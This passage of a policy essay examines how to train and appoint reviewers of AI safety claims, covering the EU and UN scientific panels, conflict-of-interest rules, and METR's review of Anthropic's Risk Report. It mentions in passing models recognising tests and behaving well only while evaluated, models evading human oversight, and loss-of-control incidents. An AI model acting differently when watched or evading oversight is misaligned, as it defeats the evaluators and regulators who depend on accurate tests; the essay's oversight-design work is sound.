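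A statistician should start with an advantage in reviewing AI research, because a missing control group or a sample too small for its conclusion is much the same mistake in any field. She would need training to judge whether testers had tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether the model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

### Does a young field make it easier?

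Newcomers to AI safety have less to catch up on than newcomers to physics, because the published literature is small and few specialists have spent decades in the field. Methods also go out of date quickly, so experienced people have to keep learning. ARENA, a London training programme in AI safety, says that leading techniques can become obsolete within months.

A newcomer can read every paper on a type of safety test and still not know how often a company repeats it, which results it discards, or what its engineers do when a test fails. She also has to keep up after the course ends, because her knowledge of AI could be outdated enough to mislead her within a year. Collins's knowledge of underground detectors took up to ten years to reach that point.

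The youth of the field therefore helps most with following an argument. It does little for someone trying to work out what is missing.

A dispute about METR's staff bears on how much prior experience in AI safety specialists need. In a public online exchange about whether METR had taken talent from other safety work, Beth Barnes wrote that only two or three of its employees had held full-time roles in technical AI safety before they joined. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, including Barnes. Some had studied for doctorates in an AI safety group at Berkeley, and others had held summer fellowships or made grants.

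Barnes answered that she was counting full-time technical jobs, not everyone with some connection to the field. METR had hired one of the 14 straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. She accepted that an earlier version of her claim was an overstatement.

Both sides seem to have been largely right. METR's hiring suggests that a previous job in technical safety isn't essential. But many of these people had spent years in the sort of informal contact that Collins considers important, so they aren't good evidence that complete outsiders can learn the work quickly. Their research roles are also more demanding than serving on a panel.

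### What AI training programmes can show

ARENA ran its eighth programme from 25 May to 26 June 2026. The first of the five weeks was optional and covered the basics of neural networks. The other four covered the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward), evaluations and a final project. There were 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and eight had worked or done research in AI safety before.

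On average, participants rated their ability in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 afterwards. They thought learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken about 9.6 weeks. Evaluations seemed easiest to learn alone, taking an estimated 1.3 weeks compared with one week on the course.

These figures are encouraging for a review body, but they measure only the participants' confidence. Nobody gave them a flawed experiment to see whether they could find the flaw. Some also wanted more guidance, which reviewers would need, on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

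Six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them through the programme. ARENA noted in an earlier call for applicants that its alumni include engineers at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but its intake is so selective that some of them would probably have got those jobs anyway.

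MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) offers a longer, mentored research fellowship. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, and its autumn programme lasts 10. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer programme and about 120 received offers. By its own count, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security.

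A review body can't use that 80% to estimate how many ordinary scientists would succeed, because MATS selects people who are already able and interested in the field. MATS also warns that its voluntary alumni survey is skewed towards successful alumni and should be treated only as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS's analysis of its own admissions, found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but across three intakes they didn't predict how mentors later rated the fellows. Everything MATS could measure from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the intake. The samples were small, with 55 to 67 fellows each, and left out everyone MATS had rejected, which can hide a test's predictive value. Even so, organisers would do better to ask candidates to review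 a short report than to rely on a coding score.

Training can also create new ties to AI companies and the AI safety field. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among other places, and recorded in 2024 that some alumni had joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of a model's training. ARENA selects partly for people likely to pursue AI safety, and its participants finished the course more confident that the field was right for them. This is sensible for programmes that aim to produce AI safety researchers, but a review body that wants independent judges should pay for its own training and use teachers who disagree with one another.

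### A twelve-week course

A course for reviewers could last 12 weeks full-time or 24 weeks half-time. The half-time version would suit professors and others who can't leave their jobs. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time programme for people in that position, but it teaches technical safety research, not reviewing.

For the first three weeks, trainees would read several published safety assessments, the main papers on the tests behind them, and the best criticism of both. Each week they would write a one-page summary of one argument and discuss it with a specialist. Reading alone would not be enough, since the theory of interactional expertise holds that people acquire it through conversation with specialists. The specialists should come from more than one organisation and include at least one sceptic.

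In weeks four to seven, each trainee would repeat one published evaluation, which should use public code and a model that anyone can download, so that no company has to give permission. After reproducing the result, she should change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instructions or the number of attempts the model gets, and record how much the score changes. A trainee who can't program could work with an engineer, as long as she makes the choices herself. She will see how many decisions go into a single score, though four weeks won't make her an evaluator.

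In weeks eight to eleven, trainees would review a past report under supervision. The organisers should pick one in which somebody later found a serious problem, and give trainees only what the original reviewers had. Each trainee would write a judgement and list the evidence they would have asked the company for. The supervisor would then reveal the problem. This is the best way for a course to teach trainees to notice omissions, although it can teach only the kinds that somebody eventually discovered.

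The last week would be for a blind test.

### Testing whether a reviewer is ready

Collins's second experiment is a good model for the test. Specialists who did not teach the course would write eight questions about two reports that nobody taking the test has seen. One report would contain planted errors and the other would be sound. The trainees would answer alongside three specialists and two able scientists who had not taken the course. Four more specialists would mark the answers, with the names removed, on the same four-point scale.

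A fair pass mark would be halfway between the specialists' average score and the untrained scientists' average score. In Collins's test those averages were about 27 and 19, so the pass mark would have been 23. Collins would have passed with 25, and the astronomers and astrophysicists would have failed as a group. If the untrained scientists score as well as the specialists, the test shouldn't be used to pass anyone, because either it is too easy or the markers can't tell good answers from bad ones.

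Somebody should edit the answers into a common style before they are marked. In 2015 a physicist from outside the field rated Collins well below the gravitational-wave physicists, and Collins thought his writing style might have been the reason. Each trainee should also defend her answers in person for half an hour, since a friend or an AI model could have helped write them.

Some failures should count against a trainee whatever her total:

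- She can't restate the company's argument in a way that its own staff would accept.
- She condemns the sound report as readily as the flawed one.
- She finds errors but can't say which of them would change the conclusion.
- She can't name any further evidence that she would want to see.
- She repeats one teacher's opinion on a question that divides specialists, without knowing that it divides them.
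- She gives confident answers to questions that the reports don't contain enough information to settle.

Missing several planted errors should not be on that list, because experienced reviewers miss most of them. An outsider's score should be compared with the specialists' score.

A trainee who fails could repeat the supervised review with a different report and retake the test. Those who pass should take a shorter test every six months, because the *BMJ* reviewers quickly lost what they had gained. The shorter test could consist mainly of questions whose accepted answers have changed since the previous test.

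### Dividing the work on a mixed panel

Few people will be good at all four tasks, so a panel needs members with different strengths. The times in this table are estimates for an able scientist from another field.

| Task | Training needed | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Following the argument | About three months | Any trained member |
| Spotting a flawed experiment | Little for general errors, three months or more for those specific to AI | A statistician and an evaluation specialist |
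| Noticing what is missing | Years | A specialist, with help from former employees |
| Running tests | About a month to repeat a published test, much longer to design a new one | Evaluators hired by the panel |

Recruits from other fields should keep using their old expertise. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community, learned its language and acted as representatives of their former field. It calls this referred expertise. On an AI panel, a nuclear safety engineer might ask what happens if two safeguards fail for the same reason, and the course would teach her enough about AI to understand the answer. The panel would gain little from appointing her if she only learned to sound like an AI researcher.

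Lay members, such as those who sat on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, can help judge how much risk the public should bear. Specialists should be able to explain to them why an experiment matters, but lay members shouldn't have to decide whether it was sound.

The specialists could still end up deciding everything. To prevent this, the chair could ask trained newcomers to speak first and require specialists to explain any technical objection in enough detail for someone else to check it. The report should name the members who checked each important finding. If only a specialist with ties to the company could check a finding, the panel should ask an outside expert to repeat the work or tell readers that nobody independent has confirmed it.

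A course can't give newcomers years of experience, so they need a separate procedure for finding omissions. Before reading the company's safety case, panel members should list the evidence they would expect a good one to contain. Former employees can add to the list as witnesses. The panel can then compare the list with what the company supplied and ask in writing about every gap, including how many tests the company ran but did not report.

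## Appointing a public panel: the EU and UN examples

Trained reviewers still need someone to appoint them, pay them and decide what they can see. By mid-2026, the European Union and the United Nations had each appointed a standing panel of scientists to advise on AI. The EU's panel can prompt an investigation of a particular company, and the EU must publish the panel members' declarations of interest. The UN's panel writes reports for governments, and its first report contained no such declarations.

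### How the EU chose 60 experts

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created the EU panel to support the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. The Commission must hold an open call for candidates and may appoint up to 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms.

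Applications opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate in a relevant subject or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing models, assessing risk or measuring computing power. Zenner (2025) reported in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that hundreds applied.

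The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after the deadline. If a second round took as long, the panel could be short of members for much of a two-year term. The regulation sensibly provides for a reserve list of qualified candidates who were not appointed, so the Commission can replace a member without running another round.

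Nationality rules restrict the Commission's choice considerably. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable people apply and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries. On a full panel of 60, that leaves at most 12 seats for the rest of the world, including the US, where most frontier developers are based.

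Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, blamed the member states, which had to approve the regulation and used that power to press for quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with frontier AI. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for missing expertise and to recruit people who had tested models and scrutinised industry claims while working outside the leading companies.

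The European Commission's list of members suggests the quotas left some room for this. Of the 60 members, 49 are nationals of the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, seven have the maximum of three, and only Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members include two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians. Among them are Miles Brundage and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about advanced AI. The list can't show whether the Commission turned away better specialists to meet the quotas.

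National balance also doesn't prevent other kinds of concentration. Ten of the 60 panel members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. That doesn't make them a voting bloc, but a body that balances its panel by country should also check how many members share an employer, funder or research network.

### The votes needed to act

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. It can also hold hearings and ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. The regulation sets a different threshold for each.

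| Action | Support needed | Number on a full panel | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Three members ask the chair | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Request for company information | A rapporteur, with the approval of a third of members | 20 | The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
| Qualified alert | A simple majority of members | 31 | The AI Office acts or closes the alert |

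An alert needs the votes of a majority of all members, so a member who is ill, busy or recused has the same effect as one who votes no. If 12 members had ties to a company and stepped aside, an alert about it would need 31 of the remaining 48 votes, or 65%. Recusal would then protect the companies with the most ties to scientists. A better rule would require a majority of the members eligible to vote, with a minimum number taking part.

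The panel's rules of procedure may ease this problem, because they must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. This could help the panel reach 31 votes, but an alert that passed because 20 members did not respond would be easier for a company to attack.

Requests for information have a different weakness. Only a rapporteur, the member who leads a task, can make one, and the Commission appoints the rapporteurs after consulting the chair. Members may start preparing an alert on their own, but they apparently cannot request a company's documents until the Commission appoints a rapporteur. The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The AI Office can still refuse, for example to protect trade secrets.

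If the documents do arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see them. At least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert would then come from people who had not seen the company's evidence, so the interests of these three members matter most. The Commission must take possible conflicts into account when it chooses them, but it may still choose someone with a conflict. For a task that depends on confidential documents, it should pick a rapporteur with no ties to the company and let a few more members without conflicts check the evidence before the vote.

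The pay rules also favour the AI Office's priorities. The Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can claim travel expenses but no fee, although an alert may be the most important work they do. A tenured professor can probably afford this, but someone on short contracts may not. A fixed number of paid days that the chair could assign to any task would solve this cheaply. A hundred days a year would give a rapporteur and two contributors nearly seven working weeks each.

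The AI Office must decide on an alert within two weeks, but this period doesn't start until it has any further information it asks for. The decision can have serious consequences because, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate the companies behind general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

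An earlier draft had no deadlines for handling the panel's requests. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, objected to this in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), and the final regulation includes deadlines. The ICCL also wanted the Commission to publish each decision to grant or refuse a request, with reasons. Under the final regulation, the AI Office must give the panel its reasons for refusing information but doesn't have to publish them, and it can close an alert without giving reasons. These requirements are weaker than the duty Hastings-Woodhouse described to respond to the US board on nuclear weapons facilities.

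### What Article 10(2) bars

Article 10(2) of the regulation limits members' ties to "providers", the AI Act's term for organisations that develop AI systems or models and put them on the market. During her term, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider", and the sentence ends with "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

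Those last words may limit the ban to ties that could affect a member's judgement, in which case the Commission has to assess each contract. Or they may only explain the ban's purpose, in which case all contracts are forbidden. The call for candidates supports the stricter reading, because its bar on employment and contracts with providers has no such qualification. That bar applies from the date of application.

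Taken literally, though, the strict reading would exclude anyone with a paid chatbot subscription, since that is a contract with a provider. This would weaken the panel, because AI experts need to be able to use AI. The narrower ban is more workable, but it depends on the Commission's judgement, and the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions about individual contracts.

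Neither text specifically bars panel members from holding shares in a provider. According to ICCL's submission, the draft was stricter, banning "financial or other interests" in a provider and making "absence of conflict of interest" a selection criterion. Neither phrase is in the final regulation. A candidate with a large shareholding could still fail the general independence requirement, but that would be for the Commission to judge.

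In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), ICCL argued, by contrast, that the Commission had to eliminate conflicts of interest because it could not manage them, and that it would have no difficulty finding excellent academics without any. ICCL also warned that companies could overturn decisions by showing that the panel was not impartial, and cited a March 2024 drug case in which such a challenge had succeeded.

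The legal warning is the stronger argument. Company money is common enough in AI research that finding 60 unconflicted specialists, with at least one from almost every country in Europe, would probably be much harder than ICCL expected. But a company facing a large fine will have lawyers read every declaration, and the Commission could lose the whole case over a weak decision on one member's conflict. That is a good reason to keep members with ties to a company out of any work on it, even if they remain on the panel.

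### Members who work for evaluators

The wording of Article 10(2) matters most for people who work for outside evaluators. Charlotte Stix, one of the Austrian members, was at the evaluator Apollo Research in November 2025, when Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) published a report on preparing for loss of control over AI. Evaluators usually need an agreement with a developer before they can test its unreleased models. An evaluator that signs one has a contractual relationship with the provider, but its employees do not. The ban on contracts seems not to cover them under either reading, although their salaries may depend on work that the agreement makes possible.

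Such a member would not be breaking the rule, which leaves her situation to the declaration of interests, where she must list her employer. She must also list any financial or other support that she or her research organisation has received in the past five years from an organisation with an interest in the panel's work. Free use of a developer's models, like the credits that OpenAI gave METR, would seem to count.

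The rules have no cooling-off period for former employees of developers. Brundage left OpenAI eight months before the call opened, and his old job did not make him ineligible, though he must declare it because it falls within the five-year period. Someone could in principle leave a developer the day before applying, and the regulation does not stop a member from joining one the day after her term ends.

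The European Commission's guidance says that officials will decide whether a candidate's declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions. They might keep her out of particular meetings, stop her from drafting an opinion, or require her to abstain from a discussion or vote.

The form is better than many because it covers unpaid posts, patents, and past expert testimony on AI, and so includes some professional stakes as well as financial ones. The AI Office also checks applications against public information such as publications.

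It also has gaps that another body should not copy:

- It has no column for amounts, so a reader may be unable to tell a €500 consulting fee from a €500,000 one.
- The question on shares covers only current holdings worth more than €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its voting rights. Someone could sell her shares shortly before applying and leave that part blank.
- Close family means a partner, children and parents. A brother or sister with a job at a developer doesn't count, unless the member mentions it under "other relevant information".
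- Members' declarations are public only while they serve, which makes it difficult to reassess an old decision.

The Commission also asks search engines not to show the declarations in their results. This protects the privacy of members and their families, but someone who looks up an expert quoted in the news won't come across her declaration. A reader who does find it may not learn how officials responded, because the regulation requires them to publish members' interests but not the restrictions placed on members. Readers would learn more from a line under each declaration, such as "does not take part in work on company X", than from the form itself.

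Some members may also have ties to the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the secretariat that manages conflicts of interest. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired METR and other outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs that models were evading human oversight. If a member's employer had such a contract, the employer would earn money from the office she advises. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who is also on the panel's list, has become Lead Scientific Adviser in the EU's enforcement of the Act. He is well placed to explain the panel's work to officials, but someone else should probably lead any review of how those officials handled an alert.

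If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, the regulation requires it to consider whether the appointment would affect her existing work for the panel. If it would, another member takes over that work. The same test would make sense when the Commission hires a member's employer.

### The meeting of 9 October 2026

The panel's first publicly known response to events was a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and "monitorability", roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

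The European Commission's account of the meeting is a single sentence and doesn't name the incidents. If they included the July attack on Hugging Face, the panel discussed it about three months later. That is quick for a committee of 60 people appointed only in June, but slow compared with the two weeks the AI Office has to deal with an alert. Nothing in the regulation would have stopped members from preparing an alert sooner, though they would not have been paid for the work.

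The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no opinion or alert from the meeting. The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The panel could have issued alerts even if none are public. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but its list of documents to publish doesn't mention alerts. The AI Office could therefore receive and close an alert before anyone outside knew about it. Secrecy may be necessary while officials investigate a dangerous model, but the case for it is much weaker once they have closed the alert. They could then at least publish how many alerts they had received and what they did about them.

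### The UN panel and its critics

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. This gave the UN plenty of choice, but a large pool doesn't ensure that the members are independent. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist, and the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, appointed the members for three years.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
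|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years |
| Appointed by | European Commission | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
| Main work | Advice on enforcing the AI Act, and alerts about particular models | Reports on the state of the science |
| Secretariat | AI Office and Joint Research Centre | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
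| Members' interests | Public declarations | None in the preliminary report |

The panel published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026, and five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden soon criticised it. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had to show its independence from both industry and governments, and that neither the report nor the documents on how the panel is organised did so.

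Tucker and colleagues object to what the report leaves out about money. It names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology industry. It doesn't give the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support was in money rather than in kind. It also contains no declarations of the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues argue that readers therefore have no way to check for capture, though they say the omissions are not evidence of it.

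This is a fair criticism, and the UN could address most of it in a few weeks, because the panel has only 40 members and the EU's form is available as a model. Readers can learn very little about a donor's influence from its name alone. A government that paid 5% of the budget with no conditions would have much less influence than one that paid half of it and chose the topic.

They also argue that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members, while the harms of existing systems receive much less attention. They don't doubt the members' integrity. But the match between the report's emphasis and these members' research is weak evidence of bias, because it would also appear if the UN had chosen them for working on the most important problems. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of how the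 panel selected and ranked its topics, which Tucker and colleagues want it to publish.

The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its own claims about what AI can do also rest heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them. Some of this is unavoidable, since outsiders often can't run the tests themselves. The panel could still have marked each important figure as the company's own, independently repeated, or neither. That would help readers even if no panel member had a conflict of interest, because the panel could still pass on results from companies that do.

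The panel is supposed to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but Tucker and colleagues also complain that its report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". The panel's 40 experts come from different fields and regions, so they must have had real disputes. Recording these would also make conflicts of interest easier to judge, because readers could see whether members with industry ties repeatedly took the same side.

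Independence from governments is harder to secure, because governments appointed the members and fund much of the work. The panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting whose timetable the panel doesn't control. Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether governments could alter the panel's findings. They compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries for policymakers governments must approve line by line. They propose pooling donations so that no country's money pays for a particular report, and separating the scientific work from the secretariat, which is in a UN office with its own policies.

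The critics have interests too, and they declared them. Virginia Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the Umeå group has EU grants. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures include more information about the critics' interests than the UN report included about its members'.

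### Confidential disclosure and the Oxford cap

Tucker and colleagues describe how several other international bodies handle their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's disclosure form in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

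The IPCC's approach has some advantages for AI. People may be more candid about a job offer, a partner's shares or a falling-out with a former employer if only a committee will read about it. Confidentiality may also keep candidates who would refuse to publish their finances. A standing committee sees many cases, so it can treat similar ones alike and is better placed to judge how much an interest matters than a newspaper reader who sees one form.

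But outsiders then have to trust the committee, which is a lot to ask if its members come from the same small field or from the organisation that appointed the panel. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues prefer full public declarations and a standing committee that can require recusals. Public disclosure is also the better default for a panel like the EU's, which can trigger an investigation of one company, because it lets outsiders check for ties to that company's rivals as well.

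A review body could combine the two approaches. It would publish the name of each organisation a member has ties to, the type of tie, a rough range for its value, and any restriction on the member's work. Only the committee would see the exact sums and details about relatives. Most committee members should be people from outside the field, such as a retired judge or an auditor, because the work requires more knowledge of conflicts of interest than of AI.

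Neither approach specifies how many people with industry ties should work on the same question. A proposal from Oxford would cap the number of such experts in a panel's working groups. A limit there is sensible because these small groups do most of the drafting, and one can easily have too many industry-linked experts even when the panel as a whole is balanced.

Suppose only 12 of the EU panel's 60 members had ties to industry. If the Commission picked a rapporteur and two contributors at random, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of the three had industry ties and a 10% chance that at least two did. The real chances could be higher, because officials choose people for their expertise, and the people who know a company's models best are more likely to have worked with that company. Capping members with industry ties at one in three would prevent them from forming a majority of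 the group, while still letting it use one well-informed insider.

The insider should not be the rapporteur, because the rapporteur would probably write the first draft. The cap also needs a definition of "industry-linked" that covers employees of evaluators that have agreements with companies. Otherwise, a group could meet the cap even if all three of its members depended on the same developer for access.

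## Commissioning a review: Anthropic's risk report and METR

The EU and UN panels report to public bodies, whereas Anthropic commissions outside reviews of its own Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and are published every three to six months. Section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets the rules for these reviews. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The company has promised to work toward the practice but not to have every report reviewed.

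### When a review becomes mandatory

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely to follow. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplied a model's effective computing power by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

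A report counts as significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. Any one of four parties can make that finding: the chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps govern Anthropic) or the employee responsible for the policy. At least 200 employees also see the full report and can object if too much is left out of the public version.

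The first condition has no such safeguard, since it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its models. In July Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. That makes sense as a definition of runaway progress but works less well as a trigger for review, because outsiders can't easily see how much of a company's progress comes from its AI tools, which is one of the main things they would want a reviewer to check.

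Since 29 April 2026, the trust has been able to request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the report meets the two conditions. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report. METR reviewed parts of that report and of the previous one anyway, apparently because Anthropic chose to invite it.

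### What the reviewer sees and must answer

Anthropic's staff draft a Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy then approve it and send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

The reviewers are therefore judging a decision that the company's managers have already made. Anthropic hopes that external reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust consider the report. Other organisations that commission reviews should use that order from the start, since directors can use criticism more easily before they have accepted a report. They should also promise to reply to the review in writing. Section 3.6 doesn't require Anthropic to answer a review or to delay anything because of one.

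The terms of access are better. Anthropic can withhold material only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because it is sensitive. It can split a report between reviewers as long as at least one sees each section. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

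A full review must answer four questions about the report:

- Does it contain enough information to assess the risks?
- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
- Does the reviewer disagree with any key claim, and why?
- What else could Anthropic do to reduce the risks?

The reviewer must also assess how extensive the redactions are, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are convincing, whether they balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement. The last assessment helps readers most, because they learn whether they are missing the evidence behind a dispute. Reviewers can't publish confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

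### The three selection criteria

The first criterion is expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. Anthropic particularly wants reviewers who know how such tests can mislead, for instance because a model behaves well only during training or testing.

The second is an incentive to be candid. A reviewer's income, standing and success should not "depend entirely" on further work with Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" makes this test lenient, since an evaluator that earned 90% of its income from frontier developers could argue that it passed.

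The third is having no conflicts of interest with Anthropic. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the reporting chain can't have a financial interest in the company. These people also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, which the policy defines as a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared home.

Including the reporting chain is a good idea that other bodies could copy. If a junior analyst has no shares but her director does, the director could still soften her findings or give the work to someone else. But the rule leaves out friends, donors and members of the evaluator's board who are not in the reporting chain. It also has no cooling-off period, so someone who left Anthropic last month and sold her shares could review her former colleagues' work.

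### METR's review of the February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level AI researcher at the company, the model was not close to automating dangerous research elsewhere.

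By then, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. That month, Anthropic (2026) had conceded that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on the published report and additional material. Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It also had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

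Its most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest available answer covered too wide a range. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer staff could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero, and a 45% chance would hardly show that the risk was very low.

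METR also thought the survey encouraged reassuring answers. In the opening lines, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to help decide whether stricter safety requirements applied, and in the table with the key question it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the 11 whose answers implied less risk. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. Even so, following up only on worrying answers tends to reduce their number.

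METR also doubted, based on its earlier trials with programmers, that people could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It considered 16 responses too few, though it rated this a minor problem. Even if the 16 were a random sample and all gave the lowest answer, up to about 17% of staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence.

Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". One missing answer would not change the result much, but reviewers should ask for the responses behind a summary because nobody could have found this mistake in the published report.

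Two of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic had not addressed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. Second, Anthropic had not explained why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought it probably would be, but said it lacked the expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to investigate.

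METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so.

That is a good reason for reassurance, but Anthropic didn't have the evidence from months of public use when it decided to release the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. Reviewers also can't use this reasoning for models that a company hasn't yet released or that only its own staff use, where a review could prevent the most harm.

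METR's rating system partly hides this. METR called several problems "significant" and none "critical", but it reserved "critical" for problems that made it disagree with the main conclusion. It added that, without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as more severe. A reader who looked only at the ratings could think that Anthropic's case was fairly strong. Reviewers could avoid this by giving one rating for whether a conclusion is true and another for whether the company has shown it.

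### What Anthropic changed, and how long it took

METR wrote two versions of the review. The original covered the report as it stood on 27 April. For the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the survey's word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. METR dropped the two corresponding complaints but kept the others, and still found the evidence inadequate.

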